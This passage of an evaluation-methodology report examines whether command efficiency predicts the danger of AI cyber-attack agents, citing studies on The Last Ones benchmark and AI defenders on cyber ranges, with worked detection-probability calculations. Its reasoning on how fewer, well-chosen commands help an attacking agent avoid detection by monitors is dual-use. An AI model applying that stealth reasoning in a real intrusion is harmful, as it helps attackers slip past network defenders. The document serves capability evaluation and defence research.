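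*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that three of the five models it examined on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. On other benchmarks, it found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving the same tasks more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens on each solved task. Newer models did use fewer tokens on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, but an evaluator who tracked only efficiency would have missed most of their gains in capability.

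Token counts are a poor substitute for command counts in judging how easily an intrusion can be detected, because the token budgets in these tests include the model's reasoning and everything it reads, which defenders can't see. A model that reasons for a million tokens and then runs one well-chosen command is inefficient by this measure but gives defenders only one event to notice, whereas one that runs many commands without reasoning first may use fewer tokens and be much easier to catch.

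The Last Ones cannot show how much path efficiency matters for real-world danger, because it has neither defenders nor a penalty for setting off alarms. Even a capable agent may therefore run noisy commands that it would avoid elsewhere. UK AISI and CAISI add that the test contains an intentional attack path. They conclude that a model that completes the test can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access.

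As a rough calculation of how much monitoring could change the results, suppose each of the 32 steps takes five commands, with none wasted, for a total of 160. If each command has a 2% chance of being detected, even this perfectly efficient attack would go unnoticed only 4% of the time. At 0.2%, it would go unnoticed 73% of the time, compared with 53% for an agent that used twice as many commands. On a long attack, efficiency helps most when the risk per command is small but not negligible. If the risk is much higher, almost every agent gets caught.

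### Tests with active defenders

AISI said in April 2026 that it planned to test models on networks with monitoring and real-time responses, and Sperisen and colleagues also call for tests with active defenders. No post title on AISI's blog up to October 2026 mentions such results, but other researchers have begun this kind of testing. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) ran their tests on a live Active Directory network with endpoint protection, software that watches individual machines for attacks and can block them.

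Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, went further and put AI defenders on the network. They first let an attacking agent work alone and then repeated the attack while other agents strengthened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. These are the results with the most effective defence on each MHBench network, and with the stronger of two defending models on the other two networks:

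| Test network | Attacker alone | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 hosts | all flags | no flags |
| MHBench, 30 hosts | all flags | no flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 hosts | no hosts |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts | 45% fewer hosts |

On the company network, the defenders also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The study has commercial ties. Most of the team works for the security company Alias Robotics, and the rest work for CYBER RANGES, which supplies such exercises.

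The results show that an agent's success rate on an undefended network can be a poor predictor of its success on a defended one, but they don't show that efficient attackers do better. The defenders could repair weaknesses as well as look for intruders. A repair removes an edge from the attack graph, and an agent that arrives afterwards fails on that edge however few commands it has used. Speed could still help, because the stronger defending model on MHBench took 4 to 15 minutes to complete its first round of repairs, and a fast agent could cross an edge before a repair removed it.

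The company network also shows that detection alone may achieve nothing. A smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6. But it failed to change the stolen credentials and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 hosts, as many as with no defence. The defender would not have stopped the attack on that network even if the attacker had used fewer commands.

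Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured success in flags and hosts. To test the argument for efficiency directly, an evaluator would need to run many agents on the same monitored network and check whether those with better path optimality set off fewer alarms or kept access longer. The agents would need similar success rates on the undefended version, since a more capable agent may be both more efficient and better at avoiding detection. No published study appears to have done this.

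### Threats for which efficiency is informative

Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of its attempts on an undefended network and uses 18 commands, while agent B succeeds in 60% and uses 7. If any detection ends the attack, their chances of success are:

| Risk per command | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% |
| 2% | 63% | 52% |
| 10% | 14% | 29% |

The agent with the higher ordinary success rate is the more dangerous one when the risk per command is below about 3.6%. Above that, the order reverses, so an evaluator also needs to know how many commands each agent used.

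Efficiency is therefore most informative about attackers who must stay hidden in one particular, well-monitored network, such as spies who want a single company's designs. The evaluator should count the commands that defenders can see and give more weight to the more conspicuous ones. The agent must also have found its route by itself, because a memorised walkthrough of a public practice machine won't help it on a private network.

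Path efficiency is also informative when an attacker has little time. If a stolen session expires after ten minutes and each command takes a minute, agent B has time to finish and agent A does not, even if nobody is watching. The limit here is time, so an agent that needs 18 commands might still succeed if it runs them in parallel or uses a faster model.

For mass attacks on poorly defended systems, efficiency matters mainly if the attacker runs out of money before running out of targets. Given 100 undefended companies and enough money to attack them all, agent A would break into 90 and agent B into 60. If the attacker could afford only 700 commands, agent B could still attack all 100 and break into 60, but agent A could attack only 38 and break into about 34. At the prices AISI reports, most attackers would be closer to the first case, so the success rate and the cost of an attempt are better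 measures of this threat than the route.
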